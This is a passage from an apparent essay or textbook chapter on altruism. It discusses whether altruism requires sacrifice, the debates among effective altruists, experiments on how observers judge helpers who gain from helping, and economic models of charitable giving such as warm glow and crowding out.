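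The case for requiring a sacrifice is clearest in Kraut's example of a man who makes it a rule never to do anything unless it is best for him. He might still care about other people, and all his acts might be altruistic in the weak sense. But it would be odd to call him an altruistic person, and most people would criticise him for never accepting less so that others could have their fair share. Sacrifice is also good evidence of concern, as when Pam's burned hands after the fire are strong evidence that she wanted something badly.

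Kraut's example is about the man's character, though, and we can judge a person's character differently from a single act. Someone who tells the truth only when he loses nothing by it is not an honest person, but most of what he says may still be honest. A sacrifice is evidence that a person cares a great deal about something, but it doesn't show what that is, since people also make sacrifices for revenge, duty and fame. It makes more sense to treat the size of the sacrifice as a rough measure of the motive's strength, and to decide separately whether the motive is altruistic.

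Requiring sacrifice also has strange results. As people come to enjoy helping, they lose less by it, so a woman who trains herself to love teaching would become less of an altruist with practice. Peter Singer's *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015) describes a case that raises a similar difficulty. Chris Croy, a student at a community college in Missouri, was discussing Singer's argument that people in rich countries ought to give much more to the poor. His class had read an objection that the same argument would require people to give away their spare organs. Croy replied that giving a kidney has little or no effect on the donor's health and is an insignificant sacrifice. After long thought, he gave a kidney to a stranger, which started a chain through which four people received one. In the strong sense, altruism depends on how much the donor thinks he is losing. Croy would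 then be less altruistic for having looked up the risks than someone who gave a kidney in the false belief that it would take years off his life. The other donor might be braver, but it is hard to see why Croy's better information should count against his altruism.

It is also unclear what counts as a loss. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that a good man who gives money to a friend gains more than the friend does, because the friend gets only the money while he gets something fine. He thinks the same of a man who dies for his friends. If he is right, a wise and good person never loses by acting well, and so could never be an altruist if altruism requires a loss. A similar problem arises if well-being consists in getting what one most wants, since people who freely choose to help have presumably done what they most wanted. The requirement therefore needs a narrower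 idea of loss that includes only such things as money, time, comfort and health.

### The argument among effective altruists

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have argued a lot about sacrifice. In *Altruism isn't about sacrifice*, Jeff Kaufman quotes a critic who thinks the movement lets well-off people relieve their guilt through regular donations. "True altruism involves self-sacrifice; Singer's altruism involves salary sacrifice and nothing more," the critic writes. Kaufman answers that he deliberately chooses ways of helping that do as much good as possible with as little sacrifice as possible. A person who delivers meals to homeless people in extreme heat sacrifices a lot, but Kaufman cares about how much it helps them. He suspects that he and the critic mean different things by "altruism", and suggests dropping the word and discussing why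 the critic values sacrifice for its own sake.

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund to start GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good with each donation. Their income fell by more than half, but in GiveWell's *Excited altruism* (2013), Karnofsky writes that starting the organisation involved "no sacrifice whatsoever". He says they found the work more interesting and made closer connections with people, which easily made up for the lower pay. If he is right, they made a sacrifice in money but not in well-being. Karnofsky also says he isn't suppressing his passions to do good, because doing as much good as he can is what he is passionate about.

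A reader named Uri Katz asked Karnofsky what he would do if he woke up one morning with a passion for helping in a soup kitchen and very little for GiveWell. Karnofsky said it would be a tough decision, and there was a real chance he would choose the soup kitchen. He also said he wouldn't leave for an equally interesting but less useful job just because it paid more, unless it paid so much that he could do more good by giving the money away.

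His answers show both the use and the limits of the question about rewards. The answer about pay suggests that money isn't what keeps him at GiveWell, and that he cares about how useful the work is as well as how interesting it is. The answer about the soup kitchen is harder to interpret. His enthusiasm for GiveWell is largely an enthusiasm for helping people as much as possible, so imagining him without it also removes one of his altruistic motives. At most, his answer shows that his commitment to doing the *most* good depends on how he feels about it, since he would still be helping people in the soup kitchen.

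Singer gives a clearer reason for counting happy givers as altruists. In *What Is Effective Altruism?*, the opening chapter of his 2015 book *The Most Good You Can Do*, he writes that many effective altruists deny that they are making a sacrifice. He still considers them altruists because "their overriding concern is to do the most good they can", and the happiness they find in doing so doesn't detract from that. This is a version of the motive account that treats happiness as a side effect.

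Singer treats financial gain the same way. Suppose someone opens a factory in a poor country, pays wages that lift the workers out of extreme poverty, and makes a profit. Singer judges the owner by what she does with that profit. If she set up the factory to help people escape poverty, she will reinvest a substantial part of the profit to help more of them. If she spends it on living as luxuriously as she can, the benefit to the workers isn't enough to make her an effective altruist. Most owners would fall somewhere in between, and Singer allows for degrees.

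Will MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, emphasises how rewarding giving can be. In *Sam Harris and Will MacAskill podcast transcript 2020*, he asks listeners to imagine kicking down the door of a burning building, rescuing a child and remembering it for the rest of their lives. He thinks people in rich countries can do something comparable every year by giving to the right charities. Harris observes that the good feeling and the good results are only loosely connected. He gives to a malaria charity every month by automatic payment and almost never thinks about it. If altruism required pleasure, as Aristotle's generosity more or less does, Harris's monthly payments would be a poor example of it.

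*The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) explains why its definition leaves out sacrifice. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including it and 12.5% were in favour. Of 1,843 members who answered a 2017 survey, 56.5% saw effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity, though MacAskill warns that the sample wasn't random. When an earlier survey also offered "both", 42% chose it. He also gives practical reasons, since a definition without sacrifice suits people with many different moral views, and he compares writing it to engineering rather than discovering a truth about morality. He wanted to leave out the claim that people are *obliged* to sacrifice a certain amount. None of this settles whether an act must involve some sacrifice to be altruistic.

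Some people would find this way of life much less rewarding than Karnofsky does. *International Aid* accepts that some people can only have a truly rewarding life by giving most of their time or money to relieving poverty, but objects to asking this of everybody, whatever their vocation or temperament. Two people could give the same share of their income out of the same concern, while only one of them sacrifices her well-being. It would be unkind to tell her not to mind, but it would also be odd to call the one who gives cheerfully less altruistic.

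Singer (2015), in *Peter Singer's Most Good You Can Do*, mentions studies in which generous people tend to be more satisfied with their lives. This might be because giving makes people happy or because happy people give more. Someone who started giving only to become happier would not be an altruist at first, though she might become one if she came to care about the people she was helping.

Singer isn't very worried about donors who gain from giving. He says that effective altruists care about outcomes rather than moral merit, and don't spend much time on whether a donor is acting purely altruistically or wants a good reputation or a better life. This is consistent with his view that concern for others makes someone an altruist, because he can think the question has an answer without thinking the answer is important.

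Even so, a person who cares only about results has some reason to care about motives, because motives affect which causes people support. Singer describes the day in 2013 when twenty thousand people in San Francisco gathered to see a five-year-old who had had leukaemia ride around the city as "Batkid". The Make-A-Wish Foundation says that granting a child's wish costs $7,500 on average, and Singer estimates that the same money could save at least three children's lives if spent protecting families from malaria. Batkid gives Singer a warm glow too. But donors who want children to be better off have a reason to prefer the malaria charity that donors who want only that feeling lack.

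### Giving in order to be seen

Reputation is probably the gain that people most often hold against givers. In a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Donor-Requested Naming*, a reader complains that donors taint their gifts by wanting recognition. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers to give to the poor in secret instead of sounding a trumpet. He also promises them a reward in heaven, so secret givers may want something for themselves too.

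A donor may give anonymously to protect the recipient rather than to keep her own motive pure. In *The Life You Can Save* (2022), Singer explains that the 12th-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides ranked anonymous gifts above those in which the donor or the recipient knows who the other is. Maimonides wanted to spare poor people the humiliation of taking charity from a neighbour and feeling indebted to him. Someone who hides her name for this reason is being considerate, even if she would have liked the credit.

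Singer thinks donors today should be more open, because people give more when they know others are giving. He cites a study at a Swedish university in which 43% of students gave to a charity for children in Uganda, but 79% gave after hearing that 73% of people at the university had contributed. Harris reports that GiveWell received more than $500,000 from his listeners after he mentioned his own donations a few times. For similar reasons, Giving What We Can's *Should charity be anonymous?* objects to praising only people with unrealistically pure motives.

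An altruist can have a reason to seek publicity. The businessman wanted patients to recover so that people would admire him. Another donor might want people to notice her gift only because they might then give too, and more children would get medicine. She seeks recognition, but her ultimate desire is for the children's good. Plaques honoring the two donors would not reveal this difference in motive.

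### The six cases again

Requiring a sacrifice can mean two things. One is that the helper must give something up, which many versions of the act account already require. The other is Kraut's strong sense, used in the last column of the table, in which the helper must care about someone and expect to be worse off for helping. The strong sense is stricter than the motive account, which doesn't require an expected loss. But people who enjoy helping can still meet it, as long as they think they would have been better off doing something else.

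| Case | Motive account | Act account | Strong altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coat | No: he wasn't trying to help | Yes: a stranger gains and he loses a coat | No: he loses a coat, but not for anyone's sake |
| The failed rescue | Yes: Pam wants Jim to live | No: Jim gains nothing | Yes: she also knows that she may get hurt |
| The theatre ticket | Yes: he wants someone else to have the seat | Only if the act need not cost anything | No: he doesn't expect to lose anything |
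| The volunteer | Yes, unless her own pleasure is her sole aim | Yes, unless her pleasure cancels the cost | Only if she cares about her pupils and thinks she would be better off doing something else |
| The donor | No: he wants a good name | Yes, unless his good name cancels the cost | No: he pays for the sake of his name |
| The worker bee | No, if she has no concern for anyone | Yes: her nestmates gain and she dies | No, if she has no concern for anyone |

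## How ordinary observers judge helpers who benefit

In focus groups for *Altruistic Vaccination*, Dutch parents and young adults discussed what it means to do something for someone else. They most often gave volunteering as an example, and they agreed that people who help others shouldn't forget their own interests. This doesn't show whether they would still call a volunteer an altruist after learning how much she enjoys the work. Schefczyk and Peacock appealed to everyday usage when they objected to definitions that count someone who leaves a book on a bus as an altruist. Psychologists have studied this usage by asking people to rate helpers in short invented stories.

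### A gift card for giving blood

In *Good deeds gone bad*, Carlson and Zaki (2018) wrote eight stories about people who help. In one of them, Jane gives blood at a local clinic. One group of participants read that she did it to either receive a gift card, impress her friends, feel good or help someone in need. A second group read that she received the gift card, impressed her friends, felt good or helped someone *as a result* of giving blood. A control group read only that she gave blood. Everyone in the first two groups saw each kind of benefit in two stories, and Carlson and Zaki varied which benefit went with which deed.

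For their first study, Carlson and Zaki recruited 287 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated how altruistic and how selfish the helper, the action and the motive were, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from −5 (selfish) to +5 (altruistic). In a second study, 406 participants gave ratings directly on that scale. This study also included a new group who read about neutral acts, such as Jane going to see a new film. The table gives the average ratings.

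| Benefit in the story | As the motive, first study | As the motive, second study | As a result, first study | As a result, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material, such as a gift card | −0.88 | −0.96 | 2.54 | 2.66 |
| Social, such as impressing friends | −0.39 | −0.48 | 2.56 | 2.65 |
| Emotional, feeling good | 2.23 | 2.89 | 3.16 | 3.22 |
| Helping someone in need | 3.25 | 3.80 | 3.24 | 3.25 |

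The clinic gets the same blood in every version, so people who judged only by the benefit to others would have given the same rating each time. An act account that also subtracts what the helper gains does a little better, because it explains why a gift card lowers the rating at all. But it doesn't explain why the drop depends on Jane's motive, since she gets the same gift card whether or not she was after it. Her rating was 0.6 or 0.7 points lower when the result was a gift card rather than helping someone, but more than four points lower when her motive was the gift card rather than helping.

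Feeling good as a result did not measurably lower the helper's rating, since the difference between 3.16 and 3.24 is well within what chance would produce. These participants would probably think well of the volunteer who comes to enjoy teaching.

The motive account doesn't easily explain the smaller penalty for a gift card or admiration that merely resulted from helping, because on that account a side effect shouldn't matter. Participants may have suspected that Jane knew about the gift card beforehand and wanted it, since the story didn't rule this out. But suspicion may not fully explain the penalty, because in 2013 experiments by Lin-Healy and Small, people gave less credit to helpers who gained materially even when the helpers couldn't have foreseen the gain. People seem to care mostly about the motive and a little about whether the helper ends up better off.

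The ratings for emotional motives don't fit the standard account either. Someone who gives blood only to feel good has no ultimate desire for anyone else's well-being, but participants rated her well on the altruistic side of the scale, at 2.23 and 2.89.

In the second study, people who read about neutral acts rated them 0.32 on average. Helping for a material or social reward scored lower, so people rated giving blood for a gift card as less altruistic than going to the cinema. This needn't mean they would rather Jane had gone to the cinema, which belongs near the middle of the scale because it is neither selfish nor altruistic. Strikingly, though, they put an act that helps a patient on the selfish side.

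In *Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)*, Harrell and Traeger (2026) confirmed that people see helpers as more altruistic than those who do something neutral, but see helpers with self-interested motives as less altruistic than people who don't help at all. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Good deeds gone bad*. Harrell and Traeger also asked whether people apply the same standard to all actors. If they don't, the ratings depend partly on who the helper is, which would make them a less reliable guide to what "altruistic" means.

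### Why people forgive the warm glow

Barasch, Levine and colleagues (2014) argue in *Selfish or Selfless* that observers treat a helper's feelings as a sign that she really cares. Economists often treat the warm glow of giving as one more thing a donor gets in return for her money. If observers saw it that way, they would penalise her for it, as they do when she gets a gift card.

In the first of six studies, 256 people read a survey form that a donor to a children's charity had supposedly filled in. The forms differed only in how emotional the donor said he felt when he thought about children in Africa, from "not at all" to "extremely". The more emotional he said he felt, the better participants thought his character was and the better they expected him to feel after giving, so they evidently saw no conflict between good character and feeling good about giving.

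The sixth study has the comparison most relevant to the volunteer. Jeff reads about hungry families in his community and gives money to a soup kitchen. Some participants read that he expected to benefit, and others that he didn't. Expecting a tax break lowered the rating of his moral character from 6.16 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale, and expecting to see his name in the newspaper lowered it from 6.24 to 5.04. But expecting to feel happy raised it from 5.66 to 6.04.

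Barasch and colleagues conclude that people don't hold it against helpers when emotional rewards motivate them. The story doesn't quite show this, because Jeff only expects to feel happy, which could be a foreseen side effect rather than his motive. Also, a Jeff who expects no tax break seems generous, but a Jeff who expects that feeding hungry families won't affect his mood seems rather cold. The happy Jeff scored about as well as the ones who expected no tax break or publicity, so he may have outscored the unmoved Jeff mostly because people marked the unmoved one down for seeming cold. That would still support Aristotle's idea that people who value a good deed take pleasure in it.

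Distress is a harder case because psychologists often treat helping out of distress as selfish. In another study by Barasch and colleagues, 351 people saw the record of a donor who had watched a video about hungry children and given $5. A sensor had supposedly measured either his sympathy or his distress. Participants thought better of a very distressed donor (5.47) than of a slightly distressed one (5.21), although they also thought he was more focused on himself. They thought better of him because they assumed he was also more sympathetic. When Barasch and colleagues controlled for that assumption, greater distress no longer raised participants' opinion of him.

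When people chose between donating a $2 bonus and taking a gift card for music, observers gave distressed donors more credit than calm ones. But distressed people who took the gift card got hardly more credit than calm people who took it.

These donors felt distress, but that doesn't mean they helped in order to relieve it. In *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, people rated a helper who gave out of empathy much higher (3.19) than one who gave to avoid personal distress (1.94). They even preferred someone who gave $6 a month out of empathy to someone who gave $30 a month to avoid distress. Such people would probably have admired Abraham Lincoln for running back to save the piglets, but less so once he explained that he had done it for his own peace of mind.

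People in the same research also rated helpers with mixed motives lower. They gave 3.53 to a volunteer who wanted to help her community, but 1.99 to one who also wanted to spend time with someone she had a crush on. On the motive account, the second volunteer's concern for the community is still altruistic.

### Charity that pays

In 2014, Newman and Cain published an experiment about a case much like that of the businessman who gave a hospital wing for the sake of his name. In one version, Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores, donates several million dollars to a children's hospital because the good publicity will bring in customers. In another, he spends the same money on advertising, for the same reason. People thought worse of Mulberry when he gave to the hospital than when he advertised, which Newman and Cain called "tainted altruism".

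Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated the experiment with 501 people who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. They registered their methods and planned analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the best result. Participants rated Mulberry on a nine-point scale that combined how ethical and likeable he was with how much they approved of what he did. He scored 5.28 for the donation and 6.76 for the advertising, a large difference by the standards of psychology.

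But a reminder of the alternative reversed this result. Some participants also read that Mulberry could have bought advertising, in which case none of the money would have gone to charity, or that he could have given to charity instead of advertising. These participants rated the donor 6.56 and the advertiser 5.58. In Newman and Cain's explanation, people compare a self-interested donor with one who would have given without thinking of sales, but they don't think to compare an advertiser with a donor.

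Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, suggests that people make these comparisons because they reserve praise, trust and status for those who make a sacrifice to help. Someone who helps in public seems to be claiming these rewards, and if he is really serving himself, he seems to be cheating. One of Hafenbrädl's experiments used another of Newman and Cain's stories, in which Andy volunteers at a homeless shelter only to get a date with Kim, the manager. People rated him as less moral (4.63) than an Andy who volunteers at a coffee shop for the same reason (5.33). When Andy told Kim at the outset that he was there only to date her, the ratings were nearly identical (5.07 and 5.09).

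In a different story, a hotel owner who cared only about money cleaned up a beach because his guests wanted it clean. People rated him lower when he advertised the clean-up (6.53) than when he kept quiet about it (6.98). They rated the quiet owner about the same as one who had refurbished his kitchen (7.15).

Hafenbrädl's results suggest that when people rate a self-interested helper below someone who helps nobody, they are mainly reacting to apparent dishonesty. Alcala and colleagues similarly found that participants thought Mulberry more deceptive when he gave to the hospital. A person can be selfish without deceiving anyone, so a low moral rating for Mulberry doesn't simply measure how little altruism people see in him.

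The theory also explains why emotional rewards do less harm to a helper's reputation, since a helper who enjoys a warm glow isn't taking unearned praise or status. In an experiment with 401 people, Hafenbrädl found that participants judged someone who helped in order to feel very good more favourably than someone who did something neutral, such as going on a hike, but much less favourably than someone who wanted to help people in need. They judged someone who helped for praise, liking, trust or status less favourably than the person who did something neutral.

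This suspicion can reduce the money available to help people. Alcala and colleagues also asked participants to imagine hiring a fundraiser whose firm charged more than its rival but could bring in more money. People who imagined running a charity were more willing to reject him and let their organisation lose money than people who imagined running a corporation. Hafenbrädl gives the real example of Daniel Pallotta, whose company had raised more than $305 million for charities. When it came out that he earned close to $400,000, the public was outraged, his company collapsed, and donations to the charities he represented fell sharply. Supporters of the act account could reasonably say that people would do better to ask how much money the charities received. But someone could accept this as advice about which fundraisers to hire without calling Pallotta an altruist.

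### What helpers say about themselves

Observers may think less of a helper who announces a good motive, though they may give credit for honesty to one who admits a selfish motive. Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues (2026), in *Charity or Solidarity*, ran seven studies with 1,690 people on donors who give the same amount for different good reasons. In the first study, Will gives $100 out of generosity and Jon gives $100 out of justice. Of 100 participants, 64 thought Will was more genuine, and 77 thought Jon was more eager to show others that the cause was right. Donors moved by generosity also seemed warmer when the experimenter described the donors' motives. When donors described their own motives, participants rated them all lower, and lowered their ratings most for those who claimed generosity. Participants seem to have wondered whether the donors were hiding a wish for admiration.

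Some of the motives people attribute to helpers are neither plainly selfish nor plainly selfless. In *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025), observers more often thought a helper was acting for the sake of a relationship if he helped family rather than strangers, or if he revealed his identity only to the recipient rather than to everyone or no one. In an earlier version of this work, Loustau, McManus and colleagues (2023) found that people judged relationship motives to be morally better than wanting a good reputation but not as good as virtue. A woman who gives her sister a kidney might therefore get a little less credit than a stranger who did the same, even from people who don't think her selfish.

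### How much the ratings can settle

If the dispute is about what "altruism" means in everyday speech, these experiments are evidence for the motive account. The blood donor's motive changed her rating far more than what she gained did. But the ratings may partly measure approval or disapproval of the helper rather than the meaning of the word. In Carlson and Zaki's first study, ratings of the helper, the action and the motive correlated very strongly (0.86 to 0.94). Participants may think an action is altruistic exactly when its motive is, or they may just have been giving their general opinion of Jane in all three ratings.

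Their second study put "selfish" and "altruistic" at opposite ends of one scale, which assumes that the more selfish an act is, the less altruistic it is. An economist would reject that assumption, because on the economist's definition a gift can have a selfish motive and still be altruistic. In the first study, people rated the two separately and the correlation was only −0.44, so many participants can't have treated them as exact opposites.

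People may also use the word "altruistic" inconsistently. Alcala and colleagues asked whether Mulberry had acted as altruistically as he could have. People gave the advertiser a higher score than the hospital donor, 4.96 to 3.98. After the reminder, they scored the donor higher, 5.28 to 3.34. A consistent definition can't fit both verdicts, because the reminder added no information about Mulberry's motives. At least one verdict depends on what people happened to be thinking about.

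A survey also cannot show whether anyone has an altruistic motive. A psychological egoist can agree that "altruistic" means "done out of concern for someone else" and still say that no act fits that description, just as people can agree on what "witch" means even if no witches exist.

The experiments are also limited by their use of invented stories. Carlson and Zaki point out that their participants read about good deeds instead of watching them, and people may judge a friend who gives blood differently from Jane, whom they know only from a sentence or two. The stories also state the helper's motive, and participants had no reason to doubt it. The control group, who read only that Jane gave blood, rated her about as highly as people who were told that she wanted to help. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge from the deed and whatever the helper tells them.

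## Why a gift does not reveal the giver's motive

Psychologists who ask people to judge a blood donor can tell them whether she wanted a gift card or wanted to help. Onlookers aren't given this information about real donors. Suppose three neighbours each put £10 into a collection for a food bank. One wants local families to have enough to eat, another enjoys giving, and the third doesn't want to look mean in front of the collector. The food bank gets £30, and an onlooker who sees three identical gifts can't tell the motives apart.

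Asking people why they gave may not reveal their motives, because people sometimes lie about their reasons and can also be wrong about them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. People could easily make the same kind of mistake about why they gave to charity, where some reasons are more flattering than others.

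A gift is evidence for one motive over another only if people with that motive are more likely to give. All three neighbours gave, so their gifts don't favour any of the motives. To tell the motives apart, one has to change the situation so that they lead to different acts. If the collector had left an envelope instead of waiting at the door, the neighbour who worried about looking mean would probably have kept her £10. If a supermarket had already stocked the food bank for the year, the neighbour who cared about local families would have had no reason to give, while the one who enjoys giving might have given anyway. Imagining that somebody else had already fed Emma's sick neighbour, or that Lincoln could have taken a pill to stop worrying about the pigs, separates motives in the same way. Economists have made such changes with real money.

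### One choice, several motives

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money she and another player will get. The other player can't reward or punish her, so her choice ought to show what she wants for each of them. But Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) argue in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that even here a single choice rarely reveals a single motive.

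In one experiment, 83 people watched four computer programs play and tried to predict their choices. The utilitarian program gave equal weight to both players' payoffs, and the selfish program counted only its own. The competitive program was set to maximize its own payoff and minimize the other player's, and the masochistic program was set to lose. The table shows which options each program took.

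| What the option changes, compared with the alternative | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive | Masochistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser gets 4 more, other gets 2 more | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |
| Chooser gets 2 more, other gets 4 more | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Chooser gets 2 less, other gets 4 more | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses | Takes it |
| Chooser gets 2 more, other gets 4 less | Refuses | Takes it | Takes it | Refuses |

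The choice in the first row hardly separates the programs. The choice in the third row, where the chooser gives up some of their own payoff to help the other player, looks like the best evidence of generosity. It rules out the selfish and competitive programs, but not the masochistic one, which takes the same option while ignoring the other player's payoff. Few donors want to be poorer, but someone who gives money away to punish herself would look as generous as someone who gives to help others.

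A more common difficulty arises when a player divides a fixed sum. Suppose she has $10 and gives half of it to a stranger who has nothing. She may want the stranger to have more money, or she may dislike inequality and want to close the gap between them. Every dollar she gives does both. One could separate the motives by asking her to choose between $5 for each of them and $5 for herself and $8 for the stranger. She will choose the second option, which costs her nothing, if she wants the stranger to have more money, and the first if she only wants equality.

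The distinction between altruism and dislike of inequality matters for the motive account, because someone can want an equal division without caring about the person who gains from it. It may also matter in practice. In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed how individuals responded to what others did in two classic experiments where players contributed to a common fund. They found evidence for dislike of inequality but little for altruism or warm glow.

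Many varied choices are more informative than one. Stanley and colleagues had people make choices over a wide range of payoffs and compared 526 formulas for what they might want. The best formula had separate terms for a player's own payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. Stanley and colleagues warn that researchers who use a formula without a term for altruism can mistake concern for others for dislike of inequality. Their formula covers only what people want each player to end up with, so it can't detect concern for reputation or self-image.

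### Andreoni's model

James Andreoni published the best-known model of charitable giving in 1989 and 1990. In his model a donor's satisfaction, or utility, depends on up to three things:

*U* = *u*(*x*, *G*, *g*)

Here *x* is what she keeps for herself, *G* is the total the charity receives from everybody, and *g* is her own gift. Her gift adds to the charity's total and may also matter to her in itself. Andreoni called the second effect a **warm glow**.

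Economists call a donor a pure altruist if she cares about her own consumption (*x*) and the charity's total funding (*G*), but not separately about the size of her own gift (*g*). Philosophers use the term differently, since an economist's pure altruist may value her own consumption highly as long as she doesn't mind who funds the charity. An impure altruist cares about all three, and a donor who cares only about *x* and *g* gives purely for the warm glow.

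Suppose a donor has £40 and gives £10 to a food bank that receives £20 from other people. She keeps £30 and the food bank has £30. The government then taxes her £5 and passes it to the food bank, so she has £35 and the food bank has £25 before she gives anything. If she is a pure altruist, she cuts her gift to £5. She and the food bank then have £30 each, as before, because the tax has given her no reason to prefer a different split. Economists call this complete crowding out.

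If she enjoys giving, she cuts her gift by less than £5, because paying a tax doesn't give her the same glow. How much less depends on her preferences. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give*, use this formula:

*U* = (1 − *α* − *β*) ln *x* + *α* ln *G* + *β* ln *g*

The logarithms (ln) mean that an extra pound matters less the more pounds there already are. The weight *α* measures concern for the charity's total and *β* measures warm glow. Applying the formula to three possible donors gives these results:

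| Donor | *α* | *β* | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Food bank's total after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the food bank's total | 0.5 | 0 | £10 | £5.00 | £30.00 |
| Cares about the total and her gift | 0.3 | 0.1 | £10 | £7.77 | £32.77 |
| Cares only about her gift | 0 | 0.25 | £10 | £8.75 | £33.75 |

All three donors give £10 at first, so nobody could tell them apart by the size of their gifts, but they respond differently to the tax. Even the donor who cares only about her own gift cuts it slightly, because the tax has made her poorer.

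The warm-glow term covers more than pleasure. A donor who thinks everyone should do their part, or who would feel guilty if she gave nothing, also has a reason to care about her own gift and not only the total. Andreoni later described warm glow as a placeholder for more specific accounts of why people give. So a large *β* doesn't show that a donor is selfish, since she might be acting out of duty.

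Real donors rarely behave like economists' pure altruists. A review cited in *An experimental test of warm glow giving* (Crumpler and Grossman, 2008) concluded that a dollar of government spending displaces between half a cent and 35 cents of private donations. Laboratory experiments tend to find much more displacement, often around 70%, perhaps partly because people outside the laboratory don't know what the government gives to their favourite charities.

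The way experimenters describe a tax also matters. In a 2005 experiment by Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston, people began with either $18 for themselves and $2 for a charity, or $15 and $5. When the experimenters presented these as starting amounts, giving was no lower in the second case. When they said they had taxed an original $20 to fund the charity, the larger tax displaced donations dollar for dollar. A donor who cared only about the amounts would have given the same under both descriptions, because the amounts were the same.

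### A gift that changes nothing

If the warm glow matters to donors, some of them should give even when their gifts do no good. Crumpler and Grossman tested this with students at Saint Cloud State University in Minnesota. Each student picked one of ten charities, and the experimenters promised it $10. The student then got $10 of her own to keep or share with the charity. But for every dollar she gave, the experimenters reduced their own donation by a dollar, and the instructions stated in capital letters that the charity would receive exactly $10 whatever she did.

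A pure altruist in this experiment would keep the money, because a gift would not increase the total the charity received. Among the 102 students who showed that they understood the rules, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of what they had. In similar experiments where gifts added to the charity's total, people had given between 30% and 50%. Crumpler and Grossman conclude that warm glow, the good feeling people get from giving, motivates a substantial proportion of donations, at least in the laboratory.

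Confusion probably explains some of the gifts, because a confused person could err only by giving. In the first two sessions, 77% of the students who understood gave something. After Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz to make the rule clear, the share fell to 51%. Some students may also have wanted to save the experimenters money, or thought that the experimenters wanted them to give. These explanations would make the gifts poor evidence of warm glow, though wanting to save the experimenters money would still involve some kindness.

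The comparison with other experiments doesn't measure how much giving is due to warm glow either. Suppose someone gives $2 when her gift does no good and $4 when it does. The glow doesn't necessarily account for half of the $4, because she might have given the whole $4 out of concern for the charity and enjoyed giving it as a side effect.

The design also can't distinguish altruistic students from selfish ones. The 43% who gave nothing may have seen that their money wouldn't help, or they may just have wanted to keep it.

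### Books for children after a fire

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues looked for a test that could measure both motives at once. They point out that a single measurement of crowding out can't do this. Suppose others have given $10 and a tax displaces 80% of a donor's gift. Their formula can produce this result whether she cares about the charity's total four times as much as her own gift (*α* = 0.40, *β* = 0.10), equally about both (*α* = *β* = 0.35), or only about her gift (*α* = 0, *β* = 0.80).

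The solution is to measure crowding out twice, once when the charity has little and once when it has more. A child's first book helps more than the tenth. So as others give more, a donor's concern for the child gives her less reason to add to the total, while the glow she gets from her own gift stays the same. If she has both motives, a tax should displace less of her gift when the charity has plenty.

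The economists created a separate charity for each participant so that they could control how much others gave. They paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a child whose home had suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum for the child's books, the student could add to it, and nobody else was buying the child books. Each student decided how much to give in six situations, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one of the six decisions, chosen at random. In one situation, the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In another, the student had $40 and the foundation gave $10, as if it had taxed the student $6 and spent the money on the child's books.

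This change displaced 97% of the amount when the foundation gave little, and 82% when the foundation started from $28. The first measurement alone might have led someone to conclude that the students were pure altruists, and the second alone that they weren't. One would expect this pattern if both motives mattered. But the evidence that displacement fell is modest, since a difference this large would turn up about 7% of the time if there were no real fall.

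The economists estimated that warm glow made up only about 3% of the combined weight a typical student put on the two motives. When they classified students individually, 37 fitted pure altruism, 33 fitted both motives, and 8 fitted warm glow alone. The other 7 made choices too extreme to classify. These labels are rough because each rests on six decisions and on the assumption that the formula is right.

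The size of the gifts would not have revealed which students gave only for the warm glow and which were pure altruists. In an earlier version of the paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) report that the warm-glow givers gave $21.54 on average and the pure altruists gave $20.43.

This result seems to conflict with Crumpler and Grossman's, but the situations were very different. The Pittsburgh students knew that the child would get few books without them, while the Minnesota students knew that their gifts would change nothing. Most giving to real charities falls between these two cases. David Ribar and Mark Wilhelm argued in 2002 that when a charity has many donors, concern for the total gives each donor little reason to add more, and warm glow explains most of what they give. A donor to a large charity may therefore care a great deal about its work and still respond to a tax as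 if she cared only about warm glow.

These experiments also provide no evidence against psychological egoism. If Lincoln wanted the pigs out of the mud only for his own peace of mind, he would have been just as content had another traveller lifted them out first, so he would have behaved like an economist's pure altruist. Similarly, a student who gave only to relieve her own distress at the thought of a child with no books would cut her gift dollar for dollar as the foundation gave more. Andreoni's model separates caring about a result from caring about one's part in it, but it can't show whether a donor wants the result for its own sake. C. Daniel Batson designed his experiments to answer that question.

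### Choosing not to know

Someone who wants another person to do well should want to know how her choices affect him. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people want to know this. In the basic version of their game, a player chose either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Of 19 players, 14 chose the equal split, which looks like concern for the stranger.

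In another version, the player could see that one option gave her $6 and the other $5, but not what each gave the stranger. There was an even chance that the payoffs were the same as before, and an even chance that the $6 option gave the stranger $5 and the $5 option gave him $1. She could find out for free by pressing a button.

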